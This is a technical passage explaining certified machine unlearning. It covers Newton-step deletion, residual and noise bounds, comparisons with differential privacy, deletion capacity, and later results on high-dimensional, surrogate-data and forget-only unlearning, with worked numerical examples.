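Newton's method replaces the remaining loss with a quadratic function that has the same slope and curvature at w*, and jumps to the minimum of that function. The curvature is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. The unlearned model is

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

A logistic regression with a single weight shows how close the Newton step comes to retraining. Three records all have the input 1, their labels are +1, +1 and −1, and λ is 0.1. Training gives a weight of 0.483. If the owner deletes one of the positive records, one positive and one negative record remain, and retraining gives a weight of 0 by symmetry. The Newton step gives −0.013, which closes 97% of the gap between the original and retrained weights. But an attacker who knows the two remaining records expects exactly 0 and so recognises the deletion.

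For a model with d weights, the owner can compute the Hessian in advance, which takes on the order of d²n operations. Inverting it after a request takes on the order of d³.

### The gradient residual

To measure what is left, Guo and colleagues use the gradient of the retain-set loss at w⁻, which they call the gradient residual. It is zero only at the retrained model. In the small example it is −0.009. Their first theorem bounds its length for any record:

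‖residual‖ ≤ γ(n − 1) · ‖H⁻¹Δ‖² ≤ 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)).

Here C is the largest possible gradient norm of the loss on any single record, and γ limits how fast the second derivative of the loss can change. The input vectors must have length at most 1.

The proof asks how long the step is and how much the curvature changes along it. Since the gradient of the full loss vanishes at w*, the length of w* is at most C/λ. Both parts of Δ are then at most C long, so ‖Δ‖ ≤ 2C. The regulariser makes the curvature at least λ(n − 1) in every direction, which limits the step to 2C/(λ(n − 1)). If the curvature stayed constant along the way, the gradient at the end of the step would be exactly zero. It can change by at most γ(n − 1) times the length of the step, and multiplying this change by the length once more gives the first bound. Inserting the longest possible step gives the second. (The published proof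 evaluates the Hessian at one intermediate point, which is not strictly valid for a vector-valued gradient. Averaging over the whole step repairs the argument and even halves the bound.)

Dividing the residual by λ(n − 1) shows that the unlearned weights lie within 4γC²/(λ³(n − 1)²) of the retrained ones, so doubling the amount of data reduces the worst-case error to about a quarter.

When one step removes a batch of m records, the bound becomes 4γm²C²/(λ²(n − m)). The factor of m² appears because the step can be m times as long as for a single record, and the bound depends on the square of its length.

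### Hiding the residual

The direction of even a tiny residual may reveal the deleted record. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random linear term bᵀw to the loss before training and keep b secret. An attacker who knows the whole retain set can compute the gradient of the loss, without the random term, at the published model. This gradient is −b for a retrained model and −b plus the residual for an unlearned one, so the attacker has to decide whether a random vector has been shifted slightly.

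Let R be an upper bound on the length of the residual. The theorem covers two kinds of noise:

- If the density of b is proportional to exp(−ε‖b‖/R), the certificate holds with this ε and δ = 0.
- If each coordinate of b is Gaussian with standard deviation σ = cR/ε, it holds with ε and δ = 1.5 · e^(−c²/2).

For a chosen δ, the second option requires c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)). It usually needs much less noise than the first, although the δ makes it look weaker. The average length of b is dR/ε under the first option and about √d · cR/ε under the second. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784, and with δ = 10⁻⁴, b is over six times as long under the first option.

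The owner has to choose σ when training the model, before any deletion requests arrive. Once the residual bounds of all deletions add up to more than σε/c, the owner has to retrain.

### What each assumption does

The regulariser makes the loss strongly convex, so it has a single minimum and H is invertible. If λ is zero and the retained records don't vary in some direction, the curvature in that direction is zero, the Newton step is undefined, and many models fit equally well. For non-convex losses, the step may move towards a saddle point, and retraining may end in a different minimum. Guo and colleagues give no certificate for non-convex losses.

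The gradient limit C restricts how far one record can move the model. For logistic loss, C = 1 when inputs have length at most 1. Without a gradient limit, a single extreme record could move the model arbitrarily far, and no amount of noise fixed before training would be enough for every possible deletion.

The limit γ rules out sudden changes of curvature. The squared hinge loss, which is common for classifiers, violates this limit because its second derivative drops from 2 to 0 where a record crosses the margin. The curvature at w* may then be wrong for the step, however short the step is.

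The derivation also assumes that the gradient at w* is exactly zero. An optimiser that stops early leaves a small gradient, which is added in full to the residual, so R has to increase by the norm of that gradient. Guo and colleagues mention this correction in a footnote.

The proof also assumes that the residual is independent of b. This is a gap in the argument, because the residual depends on w*, which b helps determine. For example, a contrived update rule could push the sum of −b and the residual onto a fine grid. The residual would stay very short, but an attacker could recognise the grid. Adding fresh noise to the weights after the update avoids the problem. Sekhari and colleagues do this, as do most of the later papers. As explained earlier, an owner with nothing to delete must then add the noise too.

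Finally, λ must not depend on the deleted data. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, prove that the certificates can fail if the owner chose λ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on held-out records. Their counterexample estimates an average under squared loss from 999 records with the value −0.001 and one with the value 1,000. The owner can choose either no regularisation or infinite regularisation. The extreme record makes cross-validation select infinite regularisation, so the model is 0. Deleting that record with a Newton step does not change λ, so the model stays at 0. Retraining and tuning λ again would select no regularisation and give −0.001. For n records the gap is 1/n, but the noise in these certificates shrinks as 1/n² and is too small to mask it.

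### A worked example

Take logistic regression with n = 60,001 and λ = 0.01. Guo and colleagues use C = 1 and γ = 1/4 for this loss, so

R = 4 · ¼ · 1² / (0.01² · 60,000) = 1/6 ≈ 0.167.

With δ = 10⁻⁴, c = √(2 ln 15,000) ≈ 4.39, so the noise σ is 0.73 at ε = 1 and 7.3 at ε = 0.1. The first two rows of the table show this case, and the other two change λ or n.

| n | λ | ε | Residual bound R | Noise σ in the loss | Noise per weight | Cap on the advantage |
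|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,001 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.73 | 0.0012 | 0.462 |
| 60,001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.167 | 7.3 | 0.012 | 0.050 |
| 60,001 | 0.001 | 1 | 16.7 | 73 | 1.2 | 0.462 |
| 1,001 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 44 | 4.4 | 0.462 |

The sixth column is σ/(λ(n − 1)). This is roughly the most that the random term can disturb a single weight, and also the standard deviation an owner would need if they added the noise after the update. At ε = 0.1, which gives strong protection, the disturbance is about 0.01 per weight. At ε = 1, the noise per weight is 1,000 times as large with a tenth of the regularisation, and about 3,600 times as large with only 1,001 records.

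These caps use only ε and δ. Because the noise is Gaussian with μ = ε/c, the trade-off curve gives lower caps of 0.091 at ε = 1 and 0.009 at ε = 0.1.

The optimiser has to stop very close to the minimum. A bound of 0.167 on the gradient summed over 60,000 records corresponds to an average gradient of 3 · 10⁻⁶ per record, and the optimiser has to get well below that.

The bound is very loose. In the example with three records, it allows a residual of 50, while the true residual is 0.009. A small part of the gap comes from setting γ = 1/4, which is higher than necessary because the second derivative of the logistic loss never changes faster than 0.096. A larger part arises because the proof uses only the regulariser's curvature, not the data's. Heinzler and colleagues instead calibrate the noise to the curvature λ_R on the actual retain set, which is allowed because an unlearning certificate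 doesn't have to protect those records. Their noise for a Newton step is proportional to m²/(n²λ_R³), so doubling the curvature cuts the noise to an eighth.

### Why least squares needs no noise

For squared loss, the second derivative doesn't depend on the weights, so γ = 0. The quadratic approximation in Newton's method then equals the loss, and the step ends exactly at the retrained model. Guo and colleagues get a certificate with ε = 0 and no random term.

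The three records from before confirm this. With squared loss and the same λ = 0.1, the trained weight is 2/6.3 ≈ 0.317. Deleting a positive record gives Δ = −1.333, and the remaining loss has curvature 4.2. The step is −1.333/4.2 ≈ −0.317, so the new weight is exactly 0, the same as after retraining. Large gradients cause no error here either, because the error term that C would multiply is zero.

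### Experiments with the mechanism

Guo and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, with δ = 10⁻⁴ throughout. In practice they replaced the worst-case bound with one that the owner computes from the data and the actual update,

γ · ‖X‖ · ‖H⁻¹Δ‖ · ‖XH⁻¹Δ‖,

where X is the matrix of retained inputs. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the task of telling 3s from 8s, this bound was several orders of magnitude below the worst case, so the same noise budget covered far more deletions. The true residual was still much smaller. The hardest digits to remove were oddly shaped ones, because they had influenced the model most.

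| Data | Model | Time per removal | Time to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3s and 8s | Logistic regression on pixels | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| LSUN, photographs of scenes | Linear layer on public image features | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| SST, film reviews | Linear layer on public text features | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| SVHN, house numbers | Linear layer on DP features | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

For LSUN, the features came from a network trained on a billion Instagram images, and the linear layer was trained on up to a million LSUN photographs. At ε = 1, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%, but more than 10,000 training examples could be removed before the model needed retraining. The certificate covers only the linear layer, so it doesn't protect people whose photographs were among the Instagram images.

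The SVHN experiment addressed this limitation by training the feature extractor with DP. The total ε is then the sum of the extractor's ε and the linear layer's. For ten removals at a total ε of about 0.1, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy, while a network trained entirely with DP reached 22.7%. Both approaches needed noisy training for the features, but the combination's linear layer needed far less noise and could partly correct for the noisy features.

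These experiments measure accuracy and speed. They include no membership inference attacks, so the evidence on leakage consists of the theorem alone.

### As many parameters as records

The worked example had far more records than its number of parameters would normally require, but many models have about as many parameters as records. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual assumptions conflict in that case. Earlier proofs assume that the loss on every record is strongly curved in all directions but not too strongly curved in any. In a linear model, the loss on one record is curved only along its input vector. In every other direction, the curvature comes from the record's share of the regulariser, which shrinks as 1/n if the total penalty stays fixed.

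Keeping λ fixed instead would ruin the model, because the penalty would overwhelm the data. Pandey and colleagues simulate logistic regression with equal numbers of records and parameters, and input vectors of length about 1. At n = 1,255, a λ of 0.01 would add 12.6 to the curvature in every direction, while the data would add at most about 1. Their simulations use a total penalty of 0.5 · ‖w‖², which corresponds to λ = 1/n. The worst-case bound 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)) is then about 1,256, compared with 0.167 in the worked example, and it grows with n.

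Pandey and colleagues analyze typical data rather than the worst case. They assume independent records with well-behaved random inputs, and prove that one Newton step then ends within roughly √(m³/n) of the retrained model, up to logarithmic factors. They call the resulting guarantee Gaussian certifiability. Its reference model is a retrained model with the same noise added, and the trade-off curve between the unlearned model and this reference must lie on or above the Gaussian curve with parameter μ (ε in their notation).

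The guarantee also has a failure probability φ, which comes from the randomness of the data, whereas δ comes from the noise and is present for every dataset. With probability at least 1 − φ over the data, the guarantee holds for all forget sets of up to m records at once. Otherwise, it gives no protection. Averaged over datasets, the attacker's advantage is therefore at most the Gaussian cap plus φ. For logistic regression with n = p = 1,255, where p is the number of parameters, the formula gives a φ of about 4 · 10⁻⁹. This value depends on the data following the assumed model, which an owner can't fully verify. The theorem also leaves its logarithmic factors unspecified, so it shows how the noise should scale but not how much to add.

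The Gaussian curve suits this setting because, for Gaussian noise, it describes exactly which error rates an attacker can achieve, whereas any single pair of ε and δ gives a looser bound. It also depends only on the distance between the two models divided by the noise level, not on the number of parameters. Dong and coauthors later proved that, in high dimensions, a broad class of other noise distributions behaves almost like Gaussian noise.

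The choice of guarantee affects how many Newton steps the owner needs. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, had studied the same regime with a certificate that fixes ε, sets δ = 0 and uses Laplace-type noise, the first option in Guo and colleagues' theorem. They found that one step was not enough even for a single deletion, but two steps were. With Gaussian certifiability, Pandey and colleagues need only one step.

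The difference comes from the length of the noise. For a distance r between the models, Laplace-type noise has an average length of pr/ε, while Gaussian noise has a length of about √p · r/μ. With p = 1,255 and ε = μ = 0.75, the Laplace vector is 35 times as long. After one Newton step, r shrinks as 1/√n, but the extra factor of √p in the Laplace noise cancels this gain, so the noise keeps degrading predictions however large n gets. A second step makes r small enough to offset that factor.

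The additional noise increases protection, but the certificate doesn't reflect this. An ε of 0.75 caps the advantage at 0.358, and a μ of 0.75 caps it at 0.292, but the best attacker against the Laplace noise in this example would achieve less than 0.01.

In simulations with n = p between 500 and 5,000, Pandey and colleagues compared the predictions of unlearned and retrained models on new data. The difference fell roughly as 1/√p with Gaussian noise, so increasing p tenfold cut it to about a third, but it did not fall with Laplace noise. Both methods took one Newton step, although Zou and colleagues prescribe two for Laplace noise.

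In this regime, the theorem covers only small forget sets. The number of forgotten records, m, must grow more slowly than the fourth root of the dataset size, n, which is 10 for a dataset of 10,000 records. In the simulations, the error grew as about m^1.4, more slowly than the m² in the theorem.

### Deletions that are not a random sample

People who ask for deletion often have something in common, such as living in a country with a new privacy law, so the forget set may not be random. The batch theorem of Guo and colleagues holds for every forget set fixed in advance, even an unusual one. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, argue that Newton-based certificates implicitly assume a random forget set and fail without one, but this is too strong for the mechanism of Guo and colleagues.

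Forgetting similar records can reduce accuracy more than forgetting random ones, because it can require more noise. At w*, the contributions Δ of all the records sum to zero. In a random forget set of m records, the contributions partly cancel and their sum grows roughly as √m, but those of similar records point the same way, so their sum grows as m. The residual bound depends on the square of this sum, so 100 similar records can require 100 times as much noise as 100 random ones.

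Guo and Cao use several smaller steps instead. Each stays inside a trust region, a ball around the current weights where the quadratic approximation is reliable. If the loss falls by much less than the approximation predicted, the method rejects the step and shrinks the ball. The noise then depends on the curvature inside these balls, not on the worst case over all possible weights.

They tested the trust-region method on small neural networks with deliberately skewed deletions. On MNIST, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 1.4 points below that of a retrained model, compared with 3.9 points for the one-step method of Guo and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 3.2 points, compared with 9.3 for an earlier Newton method designed for neural networks. A membership inference attack scored about 51.3% on MNIST models unlearned with either the trust-region method or that earlier Newton method,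 so the trust-region method improved accuracy but not measured protection. The certificate also needs upper limits on the local curvature, which Guo and Cao estimate numerically. If an estimate is too low, the owner adds too little noise.

### Unlearning without the original data

A Newton step needs the Hessian on the retain set, but a company may no longer have its training data. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, use a surrogate dataset with similar statistics. They compute the Hessian on the surrogate data and subtract the forget set's contribution. The gradient on the retain set can be computed from the forget set alone, because the gradient on all the training data is zero at w*. The company must therefore still have the records it is deleting.

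The price is extra noise. For source and surrogate datasets of equal size n, their bound on the distance to the retrained model is

2γLm²/(α³n²) + 2mnβ · TV · g/(nα − mβ)².

The first term is the usual error of a Newton step. The second comes from the surrogate and contains TV, the total variation distance between the two data distributions. L bounds the gradients, α and β are the lowest and highest curvature of the loss, and g is the norm of the gradient on the forget set. The first term shrinks as (m/n)², but the second shrinks only as m/n.

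In a hypothetical example with n = 60,000, m = 100, α = 0.1 and all other constants equal to 1, the first term is 0.0056. A total variation distance of 0.1 adds 0.0345, so the owner needs about seven times as much noise.

However, no one can compute that distance without the source data, so Basaran and colleagues estimate it. They train a second classifier on the surrogate data and compare its predictions with those of the original model. They also use the original model to generate artificial inputs that resemble its training data, then measure how these differ from the surrogate inputs by training a neural network to find the function that best separates the two sets. If the network misses the best function, its estimate is too low and the owner adds too little noise. Basaran and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may be weaker when the distance is only an estimate. They also tuned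 the constants α, β, γ and L for each experiment.

On three image datasets, the method stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the retrained model's test accuracy. A membership inference attack was right between 48.8% and 52.6% of the time, about as often as against retrained models. An owner can't use an attack this close to guessing to judge whether the noise is sufficient.

### The cost of second-order methods

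An owner who wants less noise can take more Newton steps. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that near the retrained model, each step roughly squares the remaining error. After K steps, the error is of the order of (m/n)^(2^K), up to logarithmic factors. If the owner deletes one record in a thousand (m/n = 10⁻³), the error is roughly 10⁻⁶ after one step and 10⁻¹² after two.

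This speed depends on starting close enough to the solution, because a plain Newton step can overshoot from further away. In *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, Doikov and Koloskova (2026) add a term to the Hessian that grows with the current gradient. The term shortens the steps when the model is far from the solution and fades as the model approaches it. They prove that the method converges from any starting point for linear models with losses such as the logistic and the exponential.

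They also show what determines the distance. For the regulariser used above, the original and retrained models are at most

(m/n) · π/λ

apart, where π is the length of the gradient of the deleted records' loss, including the regulariser, at the retrained model. Doikov and Koloskova interpret π as a prediction error. If the retrained model predicts the deleted records well without having seen them, they had little influence in the first place, and there is little to undo.

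Newton's method takes on the order of M · √(mπ/(nλ)) steps plus a logarithm of the required precision, where π is now measured at the original model. M is 0 for squared loss and 1 for logistic loss. The step count for gradient descent also grows only logarithmically with the required precision, but it is multiplied by a factor that increases with the size of the data matrix and with 1/λ. This factor can reach the thousands on poorly conditioned data.

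After the last step, Doikov and Koloskova add Gaussian noise, with less of it in directions where the retained inputs vary a lot, because changes to the weights affect predictions most in those directions. For δ = 10⁻⁴ and ε below 1, the noise scale is 8.9 times the remaining distance divided by ε. Halving the noise at the same ε requires halving that distance, which takes only a small, fixed number of extra Newton steps.

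Each of those steps takes a lot of computation, though, because it requires a pass over the retained data and solving a linear system with one equation per weight. Solving the system directly takes about half a billion operations for 784 weights and 10¹⁸ for a million. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which solves the system approximately and stops once the error falls below a chosen tolerance. A looser tolerance saves time but leaves a larger error that the noise must hide.

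## How much cheaper unlearning can be than differential privacy

An owner who trains with DP can answer a deletion request by leaving the model as it is, without a Newton step or any other correction, because the model already hides each record. The drawback is that the noise added during training has to protect everyone in the dataset, including the many people who will never ask for deletion. An unlearning algorithm only has to hide the error left after its correction.

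### DP as unlearning without an update

For one deletion, DP training gives a certificate with the same ε and δ, but the guarantee weakens as deletions add up. Suppose training satisfies DP with ε = 0.1 and 20 people ask for deletion. Removing each record can multiply the probability of an event by up to e^0.1, so removing all 20 can multiply it by up to e². By this property, called group privacy, ε grows to 2 and the cap on the attacker's advantage rises from 0.050 to 0.762. A δ of 10⁻⁵ grows about 60-fold, to 6 · 10⁻⁴.

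Some of this increase comes from measuring privacy in ε. If the owner adds just enough Gaussian noise for (0.1, 10⁻⁵)-DP, μ is about 0.033 for one record and 0.65 for 20, which caps the advantage at 0.26, still far above 0.05. To guarantee ε = 0.1 for all 20 records together, the owner needs ε = 0.005 per record, which takes roughly 20 times as much noise.

DP is sufficient for certified unlearning but not necessary. The nearest-neighbour classifier of Guo and colleagues, described earlier, unlearns a record exactly, although anyone who can read the classifier knows with certainty who is in the data. They describe retraining and DP as the two extremes of a trade-off. Retraining requires computation at every deletion request, while DP reduces accuracy from the start.

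For a strongly convex loss, the noise on the two routes can be compared directly. To publish the minimiser with DP for groups of m records, the owner has to hide the largest distance that m records can move it. Heinzler and colleagues bound this distance by mL/(λn), where L limits the gradient of the loss on one record and λ is the curvature. After a Newton step, the distance to the retrained model is at most m²L²M/(2λ³n²), where M limits how fast the curvature can change. For a given ε and δ, the Gaussian noise is proportional to the distance on both routes. In a hypothetical case with n = 60,000, λ = 0.1 and L = M = 1, the bounds are:

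| Deletions m | Distance to hide with DP | Distance to hide after a Newton step | DP noise relative to Newton noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00017 | 0.00000014 | 1,200 times |
| 20 | 0.0033 | 0.000056 | 60 times |
| 200 | 0.033 | 0.0056 | 6 times |
| 1,200 | 0.2 | 0.2 | equal |

For 20 deletions, unlearning needs 60 times less noise than differential privacy (DP) to put the same cap on the attacker. The gap narrows for larger deletion requests because the Newton error grows as m². It also depends heavily on λ. At λ = 0.01, the Newton bound for 20 deletions is 0.056, compared with 0.033 for DP, so the Newton correction would not reduce the noise. These are worst-case bounds, and the true Newton error is often far smaller.

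### Deletion capacity

Noise makes the model less accurate, so Sekhari and colleagues measure an unlearning method by its deletion capacity, the largest number of records it can unlearn while the expected loss on new data stays within 0.01 of the best achievable. The definition assumes the worst forget set of each size, chosen after the training data are known.

"Remember What You Want to Forget" shows that DP training can handle on the order of nε/√d deletions, where n is the number of training records and d is the number of weights, and that the paper's own unlearning algorithm can handle about n√ε/d^(1/4). Both formulas leave out constants and logarithms of 1/δ. With a million records, 10,000 weights and ε = 0.1, they give 1,000 deletions for DP training and about 32,000 for the unlearning algorithm.

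The difference follows from the two distances above. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of d weights moves the model by about √d · σ in total, and the loss rises at most in proportion, so it stays small as long as √d · σ is small. With DP, σ is proportional to m/(nε), so m can be as large as about nε/√d. After a Newton step, σ is proportional to m²/(n²ε), so m can be as large as about n√ε/d^(1/4).

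Unlike Guo and colleagues' algorithm, Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm lets the owner discard the training data after training. The owner trains without noise and stores the Hessian of the training loss at the final weights. A deletion request must therefore include the records to be deleted. The algorithm subtracts their contribution from the stored Hessian, takes the Newton step and adds Gaussian noise. The noise has to match the largest request that the owner promises to handle, because an owner with nothing to delete must add the same amount.

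The stored Hessian has d² entries, however large the dataset. That is about 400 megabytes for 10,000 weights, but 4 terabytes for a million.

No algorithm can have a capacity close to n, even if the owner keeps every remaining record. Suppose a model estimates a coin's probability of heads under squared loss, the true probability is 0.5, and 600 of the 1,200 flips in the data are heads. If 200 people who all flipped heads ask for deletion, the average of the remaining flips is 0.4. The excess loss is then (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01, so even perfect retraining reaches the limit on excess loss after deleting a sixth of the data.

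Sekhari and colleagues prove that for ε = 1 and small δ, every unlearning algorithm has a limit of this kind, which they write as cn for some constant c below 1. They consider two populations with slightly different averages. Suitable deletions can reduce a sample from either population to the part the two have in common. The unlearned models must then be nearly indistinguishable, so they can't be accurate for both populations.

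### Why ignoring the deleted records forces the DP rate

Suppose an unlearning algorithm ignores the forget set and processes the trained model in the same way for every request. Its output must be close to the reference model for whichever forget set is requested. Since the output doesn't depend on the request, it must be close to the reference models for all permitted forget sets at once, which is DP for the removal of up to m records.

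Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, determine how many deletions this approach allows. If α is the excess loss that the owner tolerates, the capacity is, up to constants:

| Loss | Deletion capacity |
|---|---|
| Convex | nεα/√(d · ln(1/δ)) |
| Strongly convex | nε√α/√(d · ln(1/δ)) |
| Convex, with δ = 0 | between nεα²/d and nεα/d |

The first two rows are tight, because DP training reaches these values and for some losses no algorithm of this type can exceed them. In high dimensions, requiring δ = 0 cuts the capacity much further, by a factor of about 100 in the example with a million records and 10,000 weights.

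Sekhari and colleagues had shown only that an algorithm of this type can't unlearn even a single record if n is below about √d/ε. A copying argument extends this limit to m records. If a dataset of size n contains n/m different records, each copied m times, then an algorithm that hides any m of the n copies also hides each original record completely. So n/m must be at least about √d/ε, which means m can be at most about nε/√d.

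Huang and Canonne state their limit for every algorithm without side information, meaning stored data or statistics other than the model. But their proof treats unlearning as DP for changes of m records, which is valid only if the algorithm also ignores which records it is asked to delete. The exact average from earlier shows why this condition matters, because it needs no noise and no side information beyond the number of records. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (Regehr, Kamath and Lowy, 2026) likewise describes these results as applying to algorithms that use neither side information nor the forget set.

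Huang and Canonne present the deletions that DP covers as a bonus for owners who already use DP, and don't recommend it to owners who only need unlearning. They also point out that a stored Hessian or dataset can leak in a data breach.

### The best accuracy any unlearning algorithm can reach

Sekhari and colleagues left open whether the factor d^(1/4) is necessary. Regehr and colleagues show that it isn't for smooth, strongly convex losses, provided the owner stores the whole dataset. They prove that the lowest achievable excess loss is of the order of

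1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d + 2)).

The first term is the ordinary error from training on a finite sample, and the second is the error that unlearning adds. The upper and lower bounds differ by at most the condition number, the ratio of the highest to the lowest curvature. For estimating an average, they match up to a constant.

The table applies their formulas to a million records, 100 weights and ε = 0.1, with δ = 0 and all constants set to 1. The sampling error 1/n is 10⁻⁶ in every case, and the other columns show how much error each method adds to it.

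| Method | Added excess loss | m = 20 | m = 1,000 | m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP training | d²m²/(ε²n²) | 4 · 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 100 |
| One Newton step | (m/n)² + d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 4 · 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 · 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² |
| Retraining | (m/n)² | 4 · 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Best possible | (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d + 2)) | 4 · 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |

With 20 deletions, DP adds a loss of 400 times the sampling error, while the other methods add almost nothing. By Huang and Canonne's rate, allowing δ = 10⁻⁵ reduces DP's added loss to about 5 · 10⁻⁵, still nearly 50 times the sampling error. Regehr and colleagues prove that a positive δ brings no meaningful gain for unlearning.

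Retraining is as good as the best possible method here because the exponential factor stays close to 1 until ε is comparable to d. Retraining can therefore handle about n√α deletions regardless of the number of weights. An unlearning algorithm can use less computation and storage than retraining, but it can hardly improve accuracy, at least while ε is small enough to give meaningful protection. With 100 weights, halving the added loss takes an ε of about 35, and the cap on the attacker's advantage is then only about 10⁻¹⁵ below 1.

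The unlearning algorithm that reaches the optimum at large ε publishes, with high probability, a point close to the original minimiser, which still reflects the deleted records. Otherwise it picks a random point from a wide ball around the retrained minimiser. An owner with nothing to delete usually publishes a point near the retrained minimiser, but occasionally draws from the same wide ball. Any model published after a deletion could therefore also have come from an owner with nothing to delete, with a probability ratio of at most e^ε. The deleted records still contain information about the population, and the algorithm keeps as much of it as the certificate permits.

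The ball sizes and probabilities depend only on bounds on the loss and constants such as n, m, d and ε, so the noise level reveals nothing about individual records.

### Noise that depends on the retained data

An owner who stores the retain set can also use it to decide how much noise to add. Heinzler and colleagues define an algorithm's retain sensitivity as the most its output, before noise, could change if the owner added any m records to the actual retain set and then unlearned them. DP has to use the global sensitivity, the largest change over all possible datasets.

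Unlearning a record from a median can take much less noise than differential privacy. Suppose all values lie between 0 and 100. In the worst case, one record can move the median by 50. For example, the median of 0, 0 and 100 is 0, but adding another 100 raises it to 50, the average of the two middle values. If the retained values around the median are 49, 50 and 51, one additional record can move it by at most 0.5, so the owner needs only a hundredth of the noise to unlearn that record.

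This shortcut would break DP. The datasets 0, 0, 0, 100 and 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 both have a median of 0. Adding or removing one record can't change the first dataset's median, so that median would be published without noise. Adding another 100 to the second dataset would move its median to 50, so that median would get a lot of noise. An attacker who sees a published value of exactly 0 knows that the second 100 is missing.

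In unlearning, the same observation doesn't expose a deleted record, because the unlearned model and its reference have the same retain set and therefore the same noise level. But the noise level can still reveal something about people whose records remain. In the example, the owner of the second 100 may never have asked for deletion, and the absence of noise would have shown whether that record was in the data.

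The reduction in noise depends on the data. For a model that minimises a strongly convex loss, the ratio of retain to global sensitivity is at most λ/λ_R, where λ is the guaranteed curvature and λ_R is the curvature on the retain set. Heinzler and colleagues also studied the minimum spanning tree of a network, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all its points. They found almost no reduction on a Bitcoin network, but a reduction of several orders of magnitude on a migration network, where a few very heavy links inflated the worst case. In their tests with logistic regression on MNIST, weakly regularised models with worst-case noise often did little better than chance, while models with retain-based noise came close to retrained ones.

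The same analysis can improve the guarantee of a model already trained with DP. In the example with ε = 0.1 per record and 20 deletions, group privacy gives ε = 2. If the owner calibrated Gaussian noise to the global sensitivity and the retain sensitivity is a tenth of that, ε for the 20 deletions is at most 0.2. The cap on the advantage then falls from 0.762 to 0.100 without any change to the model. The owner has to compute the retain sensitivity to get this improvement, and Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to do so efficiently.

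### Noise that depends on the deleted record

*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) also adapts the noise to the forget set. Its certificate covers one dataset and one request, so removing a record that barely affected training takes little noise. The method measures a record's influence at each training step as the length of its gradient times the step size, then adds these influences over all of training, giving less weight to early steps if later ones shrink their effect. It then continues training on the retain set with noise proportional to the total.

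If the original training was deterministic, the certificate requires that gradient steps never move two models further apart, which is true when the loss is smooth and convex and the steps are small enough. If the original training was noisy, the influences are random, and Benarroch and colleagues can bound them only for ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights).

The ridge version was tested on estimating depth from indoor photographs, with 38,400 image patches as training records. At ε = 1, the median record needed 11 times less noise than a uniform level that covers every record, and 98.9% of records needed at most half that uniform level. Five records of varying difficulty were also tested at ε = 0.1. For most of them, the typical depth error after unlearning was between 0.8 and 3.0 metres, compared with 3.7 to 3.9 metres for a model trained with DP.

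Here the noise level depends on the deleted record, and the certificate doesn't cover what that level reveals. The definition compares two runs with the same noise level, even though one of them never had the record that determines it. Benarroch and colleagues argue that the level shows how influential the deleted record was but not whether it was in the training data. This is true if an owner without the record would have chosen the same level, which is unlikely in practice. An attacker who knows the retain set and suspects a particular person can compute the level that deleting that person's record would require and compare it with the noise in the published model. From the depth model's 1,537 weights, the attacker could estimate the level to within about 2%. A match would be evidence that this record, or one with a similar influence, was deleted.

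Hiding the noise level completely would eliminate the reduction in noise. Benarroch and colleagues prove that if the choice of level is itself (ε′, 0)-indistinguishable between any two records, even the least influential record gets the worst-case noise with probability at least e^(−ε′), or 90% at ε′ = 0.1. As a compromise, they suggest that the owner fix a short list of levels in advance and round up to the next one. If each level is twice the one before, seven levels cover all the records in the experiment. The noise is then at most twice what the record requires, and the level reveals less than three bits about the request. An attacker who knows the retain set can't reliably tell apart two deleted records with the same level, because the resulting models are within 2ε of each other.

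### Unlearning from the model and the forget set alone

Many model owners have no retain set, Hessian or training log, and some practical methods use only the trained model and the records to delete. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that for many standard learning algorithms, the model and those records aren't enough, because training has discarded information that the deletion needs.

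Suppose a classifier labels every number at or above its smallest positive training example "yes". That example is 0, and the next smallest is a whole number from 1 to 100. All 100 possible datasets give the same model, with a threshold of 0. Retraining without the record at 0 would give a different threshold for each dataset, but the unlearning algorithm receives the same model and the same forget set every time, so its output distribution must also be the same.

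Assume the algorithm is useful, meaning that it returns the model unchanged at least 95% of the time when the request is empty. Its single output distribution can't give every one of the 100 thresholds more than 1%, so for at least one dataset, the correct threshold has a probability of at most 1% after unlearning and at least 95% in the reference run. With δ = 0, this requires ε ≥ ln 95 ≈ 4.6. An attacker who knows the retain set only has to check whether the threshold is correct to get an advantage of at least 0.94. Radić and colleagues prove a general version of this argument for Rényi divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions.

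Medians and support vector machines also have this problem. Two datasets can have the same median, yet deleting the same two records can move their medians to opposite ends of the permitted range. For support vector machines that separate two classes with the widest possible margin, deleting a single record can make the retrained models arbitrarily far apart, so no fixed amount of Gaussian noise gives a finite ε for all datasets.

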